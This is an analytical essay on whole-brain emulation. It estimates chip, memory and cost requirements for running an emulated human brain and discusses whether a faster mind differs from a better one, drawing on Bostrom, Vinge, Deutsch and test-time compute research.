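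Supercomputers have already passed some of these estimates. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's in 2005, and Japan's Fugaku, at about $4.4\times10^{17}$ operations per second, well exceeds Bostrom's 1998 estimate. Bostrom had expected supercomputers to reach the two levels by 2008 and 2024, so his hardware forecasts held up well. Neither machine has produced a mind, because nobody had a wiring map and a functional model of a human brain to run on them.

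### A human brain on 20,000 chips

To see what limits the speed, suppose somebody has a complete scan and wants to run the five-compartment model on Nvidia's H100, a 2022 AI chip that forecasters often use as a unit of computing power.

Memory determines how many chips the emulation needs. At 16 bytes for each of 170 trillion synapses, it takes up 2.7 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), within Zanichelli and colleagues' range of 1 to 3 petabytes. Their model leaves out long-term learning, which would roughly double the total. Storing some numbers less precisely would save memory, as would leaving out the weakest synapses, if the emulation could do without them. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the emulation needs somewhere between 10,000 and 40,000 chips, depending on how much memory these methods save.

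With 20,000 chips, each one handles about 4.3 million neurons. The simulation advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe as typical. To run at $N$ times real time, the machine has to finish each step in $100/N$ microseconds. Updating one neuron takes about 345 operations, and an H100 can do at most $1.3\times10^{14}$ operations of this kind per second, so the neurons alone take

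$$\frac{(4.3\times10^{6})\times 345}{1.3\times10^{14}} \approx 11\ \text{microseconds per step}.$$

By this calculation, the machine could run at five times real time but not at ten. At five times, it has 20 microseconds for each step, which leaves 9 for synapses and messages after the other work is done. At ten times, it has only 10 microseconds for each step, and the other work alone takes 11.

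Even 5 is optimistic, because it assumes that every chip runs at its maximum speed. If the chips ran at half that speed, the neurons would take 22 microseconds and the emulation would miss its target.

Memory traffic is a bigger problem. Each signal makes a chip read and rewrite about 64 bytes. With 170 trillion synapses each carrying one signal per second, that comes to 11 petabytes per second at human speed and 54 at five times human speed. The 20,000 chips can move about 60 petabytes per second in ideal conditions, but only 10–30% of that, or 6 to 18 petabytes per second, when the data are scattered around memory, as they are here. That is about enough for human speed. Leaving out half the synapses would reduce the traffic at five times human speed to 27 petabytes per second, which is still more than the chips could handle.

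AI data centres could also do less for an emulation than their theoretical speeds suggest. Zanichelli and colleagues compare their human-scale model, which needs $1.4\times10^{19}$ operations per second, with xAI's Colossus. The original 100,000 H100s in Colossus could in theory perform over $10^{20}$ operations per second, enough for seven brains, but most of that speed comes from circuits that multiply large, dense grids of numbers. Language models consist mainly of such multiplications, whereas a brain's connections are sparse and irregular. Without those circuits, Colossus could perform about $1.3\times10^{19}$ operations per second, slightly fewer than one brain needs.

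### What it would cost

At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour, and the range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips costs $20,000 to $80,000. If the emulation reached five times human speed on 20,000 chips, an hour of its own time would cost $8,000. A senior professional costs perhaps $200 an hour, so the emulation would be 40 times as expensive as the person it was copied from at that speed, and 200 times as expensive at human speed.

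The cost would have to fall by 5% a little over 100 times in a row to get from $40,000 to $200, the point at which copying workers, as Hanson describes, could become profitable. Chip supply would also limit the number of emulations. The AI 2027 forecast put the world's stock of AI chips at about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, enough to run 2,000 emulations if the chips did nothing else, while Hanson's scenario has trillions.

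### How fast brain simulations have run

The Fudan University simulation of 86 billion simple neurons is the best-known test at human scale. Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, whose final version appeared in 2024, report three speeds on 14,012 chips. One second of brain activity took 65 seconds to simulate when neurons fired 7 times a second on average, 79 seconds at 15 times and 119 seconds at 30 times. The often quoted speed of 1/120 of real time is therefore the slowest of the three. (Simulation researchers usually define the real-time factor the other way up, as clock time divided by simulated time, so the paper gives factors of 65 to 119.)

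The team took several shortcuts that a faithful emulation might not be able to take. Lu and colleagues used steps of a whole millisecond, ten times as long as in the calculation above. They also left out learning and the time that signals take to travel between neurons. On the other hand, their neurons fired more often than most cortical neurons do, which made the simulation slower. *Digital Twin Brain*, a 2023 paper on the same project, blames memory access and communication for the low speed, more than the calculations themselves. (*Digital Twin Brain* (2023) adds that no technology of the time could simulate nearly a whole human brain faster than real time.)

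In November 2025, researchers from Japan and the Allen Institute simulated a mouse's entire cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer. The simulation modeled nearly 10 million neurons, each divided into hundreds of compartments, and ran 32 times slower than real time, GeekWire reported. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute called that speed impressive, because simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time. He thought a whole monkey brain with 6 billion neurons could fit on the same machine, but stressed that fitting a model on a computer doesn't make it complete or accurate.

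In the largest simulation so far, Feng and colleagues used LineShine to simulate 86 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about twice as many synapses as the Fudan team. The main calculation took about 49 minutes, but they don't say how much brain time it covered, so we can't work out a real-time factor. It ran at 24 million billion operations per second, only about 1% of the theoretical maximum for that many LineShine processors. With simple neurons, a processor has little to calculate but a lot of data to fetch. A detailed emulation would probably use the processors better, but the low figure is a good reason to doubt any forecast that assumes they run at their theoretical maximum.

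Feng and colleagues also found a way to save memory that would not help an emulation. Their model draws its synapses at random from statistical distributions, so the computer can regenerate the same synapses whenever it needs them instead of storing them. In a test on part of the model, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the original. An emulation would have to store its synapses, because they would hold a particular person's memories and skills.

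### Chips built like brains

Neuromorphic hardware, whose circuits work somewhat like neurons, already runs small networks much faster than living tissue does. Engineers have compared the speed of different machines on one standard model, a patch of cortex with about 80,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, and *Constructive community race* (2025) reviews these comparisons. A neuromorphic machine first ran the model in real time, and a later system called neuroAIx ran it 20 times faster than real time.

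BrainScaleS-1, the machine described in *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware* (2024), is faster still. Each of its neurons is a physical circuit whose voltage rises and falls as a biological neuron's does, but about 10,000 times faster. The circuits all work at once, so adding neurons doesn't slow the others down, as it would on an ordinary chip that has to work through a queue of calculations.

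This hardware would be hard to scale up to a whole brain. One BrainScaleS-1 wafer, a silicon disc 20 centimetres across, has about 200,000 neurons and 44 million synapses. Matching a human brain's 170 trillion synapses would take almost 4 million wafers. At 10,000 times real time, a signal that takes a millisecond in the brain would have to arrive within a tenth of a microsecond, and light in a cable travels only 20 metres in that time. Nobody could fit millions of wafers into that small a space. Small networks on such hardware show that neuron-like circuits can run extremely fast, but they are weak evidence that a whole brain could.

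Digital neuromorphic machines have grown larger. Hala Point, which Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. A human brain has more than a thousand times as many synapses. These machines are also less suited to the irregular wiring of real brains than to the regular networks engineers usually run on them. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) describes a simulation of the whole fly brain that still ran orders of magnitude faster than conventional software. The speedup was greatest when few neurons were active, which is encouraging because most neurons in a living brain are silent at any given moment.

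### What would make an emulation faster

The simplest way to speed up an emulation is to buy more chips. The 20,000 chips in the calculation above are enough to hold the emulation in memory, and spreading it over 200,000 would give each one a tenth of the work. When Feng and colleagues ran their whole-brain model on four times as many machines, it ran nearly four times as fast. Hanson's assumption that cost rises in proportion to speed therefore looks reasonable over some range, but it can't hold indefinitely. When the same team ran half a brain on all the machines, efficiency fell to 71%, because the processors no longer had enough calculation to keep them busy while messages travelled.

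The speed limit set by messages between chips is probably well above 100 times real time. It would be about 100 if all the chips had to exchange messages after every step, because at that speed each step lasts one microsecond and a single network hop takes slightly longer. But signals in a brain take time to arrive, and in Feng and colleagues' model the average delay is 76 steps. Their software uses this time to send signals early while the processors carry on working. Engineers could put neurons with very short delays between them on the same chip.

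The simplest standard neuron model needs at most about 40 operations per millisecond, compared with about 3,450 for a five-compartment neuron. Using it would cut the time for neuron calculations from 11 microseconds to roughly a tenth of a microsecond. But the signals between neurons would still need as much memory traffic, which was already the tighter limit, so engineers would also need faster memory or fewer synapses to gain much speed.

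Distillation, which means training a smaller network to imitate the emulation, could remove both limits. If the smaller network needed only Carlsmith's $10^{15}$ operations per second and consisted of dense multiplications, a single H100 could in theory keep up with a human. That would reduce the cost from $40,000 an hour to a few dollars. But the smaller network would no longer simulate most of the brain's internal workings, and its imitation might stay accurate for only a few seconds.

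Better hardware will help too, though more slowly than Moore's law suggests. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that peak computing speed has tripled every two years, while memory speed has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the speed of connections between chips by 1.4. At those rates, a tenfold improvement takes about 4 years for computing, 10 for memory and 14 for connections. Bostrom expected an AI's thinking speed to double every 18 months, but the speed of an emulation limited by memory would double about every three years.

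Even at the slower rates, memory could be over 100 times faster and connections about 40 times faster by the late 2040s, when Schons optimistically expects the first emulation. An emulation first built then might run at tens of times human speed from the start. If general AI builds one within the next few years instead, the emulation will probably start at about the speed of the person it copies.

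## Could a faster mind exist without a better one?

An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would have its original's abilities and far more time to use them. Weak superintelligence can exist without strong only if the idea of such a mind makes sense, someone can build one, and it stays as it is long enough to matter. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that the idea makes sense. Building one also looks possible, given a working emulation and fast enough hardware, since it wouldn't require changing the mind's design. Most of the disagreement is about how long the mind would stay as it is, and whether there is any better kind of mind for it to become.

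### Does speed count as intelligence?

Chalmers assumes that extra speed adds no intelligence, which is a choice about how to define "intelligence". This lets him separate an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines, from a "speed explosion", in which fast-thinking designers keep building faster processors. He holds that either could in principle happen without the other. A faster mind that is no better is therefore possible by his definition, but we learn little from that about what such a mind could do.

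The assumption is also in tension with another of his, that intelligence should be measured wholly by behaviour, which he adopts to avoid arguing about consciousness. Suppose an accountant sits a one-hour exam alongside an emulation of her that runs a thousand times as fast. The emulation has about six weeks of its own time to check its answers, and will surely do better. With no time limit, the two should do equally well. So speed looks like intelligence only if the test has a time limit, as most useful work does.

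A mind that was only faster would meet Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence in some fields but perhaps not in others. A negotiator thinking at a thousand times normal speed would have over a quarter of an hour to consider each second of conversation, but it is doubtful that the extra time would make a foolish negotiator wise.

Bostrom (2014) replaced his single standard with three forms of superintelligence in the chapter *Forms of Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence does everything a human intellect can do, but faster by "multiple orders of magnitude", so an emulation running at thirty times human speed would not qualify. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively vastly smarter. These two are close to Vinge's weak and strong superhumanity. A collective superintelligence, which the 1998 definition excluded, consists of many smaller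 intellects that together far outperform any present system across many general fields.

### A dog at high speed

Vinge argued that speed is not enough by imagining a dog's mind running very fast and asking, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At a million times normal speed, the thousand years would take about nine hours. The dog might learn a lot about its house in that time, but presumably nothing about prime numbers. Vinge complained that many speculations about superintelligence assume a mind that is merely fast. He thought better guesses about the future would come from imagining minds that differ from ours as ours differ from a dog's.

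The claim about dogs is well supported. Bostrom notes that elephant and whale brains probably have more raw computing power than ours. Chimpanzees and dolphins don't acquire human abilities through intensive training, and ants don't acquire them by living in large, orderly societies. Yet small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have many of those abilities in full. He concludes that much of our advantage comes from specific features of the human brain.

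It is harder to show that a mind could be as far above ours as ours is above a dog's, because nobody has met one. Bostrom's best evidence is indirect. People with congenital amusia cannot recognise or hum a simple tune, though most of them are otherwise normal, so recognising tunes seems to need particular circuits as well as general intelligence. If one person can lack a useful circuit, perhaps everybody lacks others. But this doesn't identify any missing circuit or show how much difference it would make.

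The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, accepts that animals cannot do what we do but denies that anything could surpass us in the same way. In an interview with Patel, *David Deutsch*, he argues that brains are Turing-complete, which means they can run any program a computer can, apart from limits of speed and memory. People could in principle add more of both. Special hardware for love or mathematical insight would not give a mind a permanent advantage either, because that hardware would itself be a kind of computer. Engineers could build a device that sends the same signals and give it to anyone who lacked it.

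Deutsch combines this with a claim about software, that people are universal explainers, meaning that we can reach any explanation another entity could. He is arguing against the astronomer Martin Rees, who suspects that extraterrestrials might understand something as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes.

Deutsch answers the dog argument by saying that the dog has the wrong program. A wolf can chase a rabbit through a forest it has never seen, which takes very sophisticated inborn knowledge, but another wolf would do the same in the same circumstances, and neither could tell a story about it afterwards. A wolf with a faster brain would only do more of what wolves already do. Deutsch guesses that somebody could install a human mind in an ape's brain by rewiring it neuron by neuron. If he is right, humans crossed a threshold that dogs did not, and there need not be another threshold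 above it. The gap between dogs and people is a single case, so it is poor evidence either way.

Deutsch's hardware argument is weaker than it looks, because it concerns only what a brain could compute with enough time and memory. Searle's man in the Chinese room could carry out a better mind's program by hand without understanding any of it. If one second of that mind's thought takes $10^{15}$ operations, Joe Carlsmith's estimate for a human brain, he would need about 32 million years at one operation per second, and 32 years even if he worked a million times faster. The claim that people could *understand* whatever a better mind understands therefore depends on the theory of universal explainers, which does not follow from Turing-completeness.

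The small size of human working memory is a good test of the disagreement. Suppose an engineer wants to know how each of 20 parts of a machine affects the others, which makes 190 pairs. Someone who can consider five parts together can examine ten pairs at a time, so they need about twenty rounds and a notepad to record the results. A fast mind has plenty of time for that. But if the effect of one part on another depends on what the remaining eighteen are doing, combining the results of those rounds won't give the answer. Bostrom expects a loosely organised group of smaller minds to fail at problems of this kind, which have many interdependent parts and no steps that anyone can check separately. He thinks a quality superintelligence could solve some of them, and perhaps a speed superintelligence could too.

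Deutsch could reply that a larger working memory is just more hardware. But adding storage to an emulation would not be enough. Its makers would probably have to alter the circuits that hold thoughts in mind, which is a change of architecture. Deutsch might call the resulting mind the same in kind as ours, and Bostrom might call it superintelligent. Either way, it might solve problems that a faster copy of the original could not solve in practice.

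More than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, and Patel asked Deutsch whether they too could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch thought they could if they acquired the necessary ideas and culture, except for people with brain damage. Patel objected that identical twins brought up in different families have very similar IQs. Deutsch suggested that some feature of the twins might lead adults to treat them alike in a way that nobody has measured. This is possible, but inherited differences in the brain are a simpler explanation. If small differences in brain design affect ability within the human range, it would be surprising for improvements to stop exactly at the top of that range.

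### How a fast mind could lead to a better one

Bostrom argues that any of his three forms of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality) could in time develop the technology to create the others. A fast mind could therefore lead to a better one without becoming better itself. He says the three forms have the same "indirect reach", meaning what a mind can eventually achieve by first building something more capable, but differ in "direct reach", meaning what they can do as they are. Speed is best for long chains of steps that have to come in order, and a collective is best for work that can be divided or that needs many perspectives. He thinks a quality superintelligence would "in some vague sense" be the most capable.

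Bostrom's example of a collective is MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a genius of Newton's calibre, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once. Better communication could join its inhabitants into something like a single mind, so a collective might gradually become a quality superintelligence. But Bostrom doubts that numbers alone can replace quality. He asks whether an office building full of hacks could have produced anything equivalent to *In Search of Lost Time*, which was written by one genius.

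Bostrom's claim that the three forms of superintelligence have equal indirect reach means only that each could eventually develop the others, not how soon. He puts present-day humanity in the same class, assuming that we will eventually build some form of superintelligence. He adds separately that any of the three forms would develop the others sooner than we could from where we are now. How much sooner a fast mind would do this depends on how much research speeds up when researchers think faster.

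There is some evidence that more thinking does not bring proportionately more discoveries. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, one reader says they compared four lists of significant advances. By their count, advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 from 1800 to 2000, while the number of scientists probably grew by about as much. The reader blames organisation, since nobody can keep up with most of what other scientists publish. Another reader, who worked on the material graphene, thinks the easy discoveries have already been made. Early experimenters attached a few wires to a flake of graphene, but within a few years a publishable experiment required a stack of perfectly clean sheets with wires in exact positions.

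A fast emulation with centuries to read could keep up with its field, so it would avoid much of the attention problem. But it would still face the harder experiments, which somebody would have to carry out at normal physical speed.

The guide argues that a fast mind could do almost anything a comparable group could, because it wouldn't have to divide the work or spend time communicating. Groups have more varied knowledge and approaches, but the guide suggests that one fast thinker could try different approaches in turn. That probably underestimates how hard it is for people to change the way they think; a fast emulation of a stubborn chemist, for example, might spend a thousand years on the wrong theory.

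### What a thousandfold speed-up buys

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job leaves the other parts taking as long as before. If thinking makes up a fraction $p$ of a project, and a mind does that part $s$ times faster, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}.$$

Suppose a ten-year project is 90% thinking and 10% waiting for cells to grow, equipment to arrive or other people to answer. At a thousand times human speed, the nine years of thinking take a little over three days, but the waiting still takes a year. The whole project goes about 9.9 times faster, and no increase in thinking speed could make it more than 10 times faster.

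| Share of the project that is thinking | Gain at 10 times speed | Gain at 1,000 times | Gain at 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

If a project is 90% thinking and 10% waiting, an emulation at thirty times human speed would finish it 7.7 times sooner, and no speed could make it more than ten times sooner. Enormous speeds help only with work that hardly ever has to wait, such as mathematics or some kinds of programming. *Superintelligence 6* discusses a similar objection to forecasts of sudden change from the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who argues that faster thought soon has to wait for slower processes.

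Even mathematics may involve waiting. In a 2026 interview, Patel and the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson discuss how it can take a century to find out whether a conceptual breakthrough was worthwhile. But much of that century presumably consists of other mathematicians thinking, which fast emulations could also do quickly.

A fast mind would have good reason to do the project differently from a slow one, which Amdahl's formula doesn't account for. It would experience a thousand years during the year of waiting, and could spend some of that time choosing better experiments, planning to run them in parallel, or replacing some of them with simulations. Cutting the waiting to six months would raise the project's overall speedup from 9.9 times to almost 20. Bostrom expects fast minds to prefer digital work because it involves less waiting, and to handle physical objects with tiny manipulators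 because small limbs can move faster than large ones.

Distance would delay communication between very fast minds. Light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the world, which a mind running at a million times human speed would experience as almost 19 hours. Bostrom therefore expects fast minds that work together to run on computers in the same building.

### Can extra time make up for lack of ability?

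Extra time might also let a mind solve problems that it would otherwise get wrong. Chess is a convenient test because players have exact ratings and play at very different speeds. Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, studied blitz tournaments, in which players have less than 5% of the normal time. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' overall ratings, so most of the difference between strong and weak players shows up even when neither has long to think. This suggests that strong players don't win mainly by calculating for longer. The study doesn't show how well a weak player would do with a year for each move, because both players in a blitz game are short of time.

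Game-playing programs can use extra time more reliably. In the early 1980s, Ken Thompson played versions of his chess program Belle against each other. Looking one half-move further ahead took several times as much calculation but added roughly 200 rating points, enough to score about three points out of four against the shallower version.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, directly measured the trade-off between training and thinking. He trained many programs on small boards of Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides. A program with a tenth of the training could play as well as another if it thought for about fifteen times as long during the game. These are old results from a simple game, and a program that searches for long enough in Hex will eventually find perfect play, which isn't true of most problems. Nothing guarantees that a dog or a person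 would eventually find every idea, even with unlimited time to think.

Language models are a better comparison for open-ended thought, and they often improve when developers let them reason for longer. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found that a small model with extra computing time could beat a model 14 times larger on mathematics problems that the small model already sometimes solved. On the hardest problems, extra time helped very little, and the computing power was better used for training. This is roughly what we would expect from the dog argument, although the larger model's advantage came from having more of the same sort of machinery.

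Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, made a model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Its score on a 30-problem competition rose from 50% to 57%, or two more problems solved. The gains levelled off after about six extensions, and too many sent the model into repetitive loops. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which longer reasoning made answers worse. Some were easy counting questions with irrelevant details added, and the longer Claude models reasoned about them, the more those details affected their answers.

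A simple calculation helps to explain when extra time works. Suppose a mind makes $n$ independent estimates of something and averages them. The expected squared error is

$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n},$$

where $b$ is a consistent bias and $\sigma$ is the size of the random error in each estimate. Consider an engineer whose cost estimates run 10% too high on average, with a random error of 20%. One estimate is typically off by about 22%. A thousand estimates, averaged, are off by about 10%, and another million would make no difference. Speed gets rid of carelessness and bad luck but not of a mistake that the engineer makes every time.

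*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Hägele, Gema and colleagues, found that the longer language models reasoned, the more their errors came from inconsistency rather than a consistent mistake. This is encouraging for a fast mind, because repeated attempts can average out inconsistency. But a person's second attempt at a problem usually resembles the first, so a fast emulation might need colleagues, or copies that started from different ideas, to benefit much.

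People make good use of long stretches of time. In *RE-Bench*, Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2024) gave AI agents and human experts the same machine-learning research problems. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours per problem, but the experts scored twice as high when both had 32 hours. The agents were faster than people without being better, and they lost their lead when people had time to learn. Today's agents are much more capable, so the figures no longer describe current AI, but they still show how much a person can gain from extra hours. An emulation should gain as much, so long as its synapses can change.

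### Today's AI is neither weak nor strong

Current AI is far better than most people at mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, which djbinder published in December 2026, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. In July, Fortune (2026) had already described mathematicians watching AI reach places "where the human mind can't follow".

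Patel says AI has progressed faster in mathematics than in any other field. His interview with Sanderson also covers why real-world tasks are hard to turn into training exercises and why AI still lacks the understanding of other minds that good writing requires. *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that babies learn language from far less experience than language models need. A system with such uneven abilities is not weakly superintelligent, because that requires roughly human abilities throughout. It also doesn't meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires being better than the best people in practically every field.

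AI's lead in mathematics could come from speed or from quality. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, the sociologist of science Harry Collins favours speed. He allows that computers make discoveries that people cannot, but credits these to endurance, speed and calculating power in closed domains with clean data or fixed rules. He argues that frontier science requires membership of a community that invents new language for unforeseen problems. In August 2026 The Algorithmic Bridge quoted Noam Brown of OpenAI making a milder claim, that the company's Astra model "isn't building new branches of mathematics".

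In djbinder's analysis, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results among the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This counts a little against the idea that AI is only searching quickly, since a fast search might be expected to do best at finding counterexamples, where a single one is enough to refute a conjecture. It doesn't rule the idea out, because large numbers of fast AIs may have spent more hours on these problems than mathematicians ever did. Separating speed from quality would require knowing how much thinking each proof took and comparing it with what people had already tried.

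Bostrom's sequence for brain emulation begins with a mind that is human-level across fields, then becomes faster, and then better. Machine learning has far surpassed most people in some fields while trailing them in others, so superhuman ability has not required first making a fast copy of an ordinary mind.

### How long a merely fast mind could last

Vinge thought that a weakly superhuman mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At a million times human speed, three weeks amount to more than 50,000 years of experience. Later in the same essay he gives a shorter estimate, saying that a mind whose capacity never grew would look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person" after a few thousand years. An emulation would live through 3,000 years in about 26 hours at a million times human speed, in three years at a thousand times, and in a century at thirty times. Both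 estimates are guesses, since nobody has lived even 130 years, and an emulation might well go mad much sooner.

Its owner could avoid this by going back to a saved copy whenever the mind wore out. The fresh copy would know its predecessor's work only from the notes, but at a thousand times human speed it could catch up within hours. A long project would be carried out by a series of human minds, none better than the first. Vinge instead argued that a mind that wants to live indefinitely has to grow, which gives a fast emulation a personal reason to want a better design.

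If Deutsch is right, a fast emulation could gain more memory but would never become a different kind of mind, so a stage with only weak superintelligence could last forever. If he is wrong, that stage would last only while useful changes to the brain are hard to find or someone prevents them. A government could let emulations run fast but forbid anyone to alter them. The ban would also have to bind rival countries and companies, and the emulations themselves, some of whom would want to improve their own minds.

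Slower emulations would also prolong the stage. If improving a brain takes about a thousand years of thought and little waiting, a team running at a thousand times human speed would need about one calendar year, while a team at thirty times human speed would need more than thirty years.

The hardest condition to meet is that no other AI is a better kind of mind. Such an AI might already exist when the first emulation runs, or appear soon afterwards without anyone improving a copied brain. Emulated people could then remain human in kind for decades, particularly if their owners wanted them recognisable, but strong superintelligence would exist alongside them.

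## Would experiments on the architecture work?

Trial and error could turn an emulation into a strong superintelligence only if its makers can afford to test many altered copies and some of the alterations produce a better mind. A rich company could probably pay for a first search even with early-2020s chips, if it dropped the failures early. It is harder to say whether the search would find much. Simple changes have made mice learn faster, but the drugs people have tried on healthy human brains do little. Researchers have learned a lot by altering the brains of simulated flies, but nobody seems to have tried to make one better than a real fly's.

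### What one experiment would involve

Each experiment would compare an altered copy of the emulation with the unaltered version. The experimenters would have far finer control than a surgeon. As *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* points out, they could make any neuron fire at any moment and set the number of receptors on each cell, even in patterns that genes never produce. They could also add brain tissue. A surgeon would have to weave the long fibres of the new neurons through the existing ones, whereas adding a neuron to an emulation means adding entries to a table.

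Somebody still has to decide what to put in the table. A neuron without connections does nothing, and one with random connections mostly adds noise. A safer method is to duplicate neurons that already work. Suppose a neuron sends a signal $s$ through a connection of strength $w$. Experimenters could replace it with two copies that receive the same inputs as the original and have half its output strength:

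$$w\,s = \tfrac{w}{2}\,s + \tfrac{w}{2}\,s.$$

The enlarged brain would at first behave as it did before. Engineers have enlarged artificial networks this way since at least 2015 to avoid training bigger ones from scratch. But the brain would gain nothing until the twins learned different things, and twins with identical inputs will stay identical unless random noise or a deliberate change makes them differ.

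Denser long-range connections might help distant regions share information, but the experimenters would have to choose which regions to connect and how strongly. Changing a learning rule could be as simple as raising the learning rate, but a brain that learns faster may also overwrite old memories faster. A simulated drug would change how strongly every receptor of one type responds, so it couldn't be tested on an emulation whose neurons only add up their inputs and fire, with no receptors modeled. A more detailed emulation would allow more kinds of experiment, but each one would take more computing power.

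In one respect an emulation would be an ideal subject. People who take an intelligence test twice tend to do better the second time because they have seen it before. An emulation restored from a saved copy has not. The comparison is also with the same person, so differences between people don't blur the result. What remains is the variation between one sitting and the next, which on a good IQ test is about 5 points. If that variation is $\sigma$ and the change adds $\delta$ points, the number of sittings each version needs for an 80% chance of detecting the gain is roughly

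$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Detecting a three-point gain takes about 44 sittings, and detecting a one-point gain takes 400. An ordinary drug trial, which compares different people whose scores vary by 15 points, would need 400 people in each group to detect the three-point gain.

### What a search would cost

At five times human speed, a simulated month takes six days. If the emulation costs $40,000 an hour to run, as it might on 20,000 AI chips from 2022, testing one altered copy for a simulated month would cost about $5.8 million. At human speed, it would cost $29 million. Testing 10,000 copies for a simulated month each would cost $58 billion at the faster speed, and might still yield nothing useful.

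Nobody would run the search that way. Most bad changes would presumably show up quickly, so experimenters could test every copy briefly and give longer tests only to the survivors:

| Copies tested | Simulated time for each | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 hour | $8,000 | $80 million |
| 1,000 | 1 day | $192,000 | $192 million |
| 100 | 1 week | $1.3 million | $134 million |
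| 10 | 1 month | $5.8 million | $58 million |

The total is about $460 million, less than a hundredth of the cost of testing everything for a month. One machine would take sixteen months. A hundred machines could finish in about ten days but would need two million chips.

The saving depends on what an hour of testing can detect. An hour is long enough to notice that a copy is confused or can't speak, but far too short to detect a three-point gain, which takes dozens of sittings. If most changes do obvious harm, as Shulman expected, the first round removes them and keeps the useful one. If most do nothing noticeable, the first round selects almost at random and will probably discard the useful change. Useless changes can also pass by luck. A test that wrongly passes one in twenty would pass 500 out of 10,000, so the experimenters would have to repeat the apparent successes before believing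 them.

A cheap search is therefore good at finding large improvements but bad at finding small ones. The price of running an emulation would fall, though. At $200 an hour, a full month's test of all 10,000 copies would cost $288 million without shortcuts. Cost could delay the search for years, but it is unlikely to prevent it.

### Adult brains and new childhoods

Experimenters could give an adult brain drugs, or change its learning rates and the excitability of its neurons. But a different cortical layout might work only if the brain had grown up with it.

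Research on blind people supports the worry that an adult could not learn to use added cortex. In the Braille experiment that Bostrom cited, the neurologist Leonardo Cohen and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disturb the visual cortex of people blind from an early age, which made them misread the dots. In 1999 they repeated the test with people who had lost their sight after the age of 14, and the pulses had no such effect.

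Raising an altered child for 20 subjective years would take about a week at a thousand times human speed, or four years at five times human speed. If running costs rise in proportion to speed, either upbringing would cost about $1.4 billion at the prices above. One full-time emulated carer, running at the same speed as the child, would double the cost. Experimenters could stop an upbringing early if it looked unpromising, but tests in infancy predict adult intelligence poorly, so they would often stop upbringings that would have succeeded.

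Emulating a newborn would also require scanning an infant's brain, because nobody knows how to reconstruct one from a scan of an adult, whose wiring reflects decades of experience. It would require a working model of growth as well, because a young brain forms enormous numbers of synapses and then removes many of them. Emulating an adult doesn't require a model of growth, so the search would almost certainly begin with changes to adult minds.

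### Evidence that simple changes can improve a brain

In 1998, Bostrom argued that the cortex is general-purpose and that a few simple changes separated us from other apes. As evidence, he cited the rewired ferrets and the fact that young brains can often make up for even sizeable injuries to the cortex. He also cited a 1991 experiment in which Bradley Schlaggar and Dennis O'Leary transplanted pieces of visual cortex from rat embryos into the touch region of newborn rats' brains. The grafts developed the clusters of cells that normally correspond to a rat's whiskers. This is about as close as anyone has come to adding extra cortex and seeing it take on the function of its new location, though again the animals were newborns.

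The ferret result has held up, with qualifications. In 2000 the same laboratory, led by Mriganka Sur, reported that rewired ferrets responded to a light as a light, not as a sound, even when the signal reached only their auditory cortex. But the region's map of visual features was less orderly than a normal one, which suggests that the region already had some structure of its own. In 2023 the neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer revisited many of the classic studies of altered and injured brains and argued that regions rarely take on new functions and mostly strengthen abilities they already had. If they are right, extra cortex is less likely to become useful just by being connected.

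Neuron counts give some support to the idea that size matters, though a large cortex is not enough, as Bostrom accepted in 1998. Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who counts cell nuclei in dissolved brain tissue, found that a human brain has about as many neurons as one would expect in a primate brain of its size. Our cortex has about 16 billion, and a chimpanzee's has perhaps 6 to 8 billion. An African elephant has three times as many neurons as we do, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, and its cortex has only about a third as many as ours. That would explain why elephants aren't more intelligent than we are. But a 2014 count found 37 billion neurons in the cortex of the long-finned pilot whale, about twice the human number.

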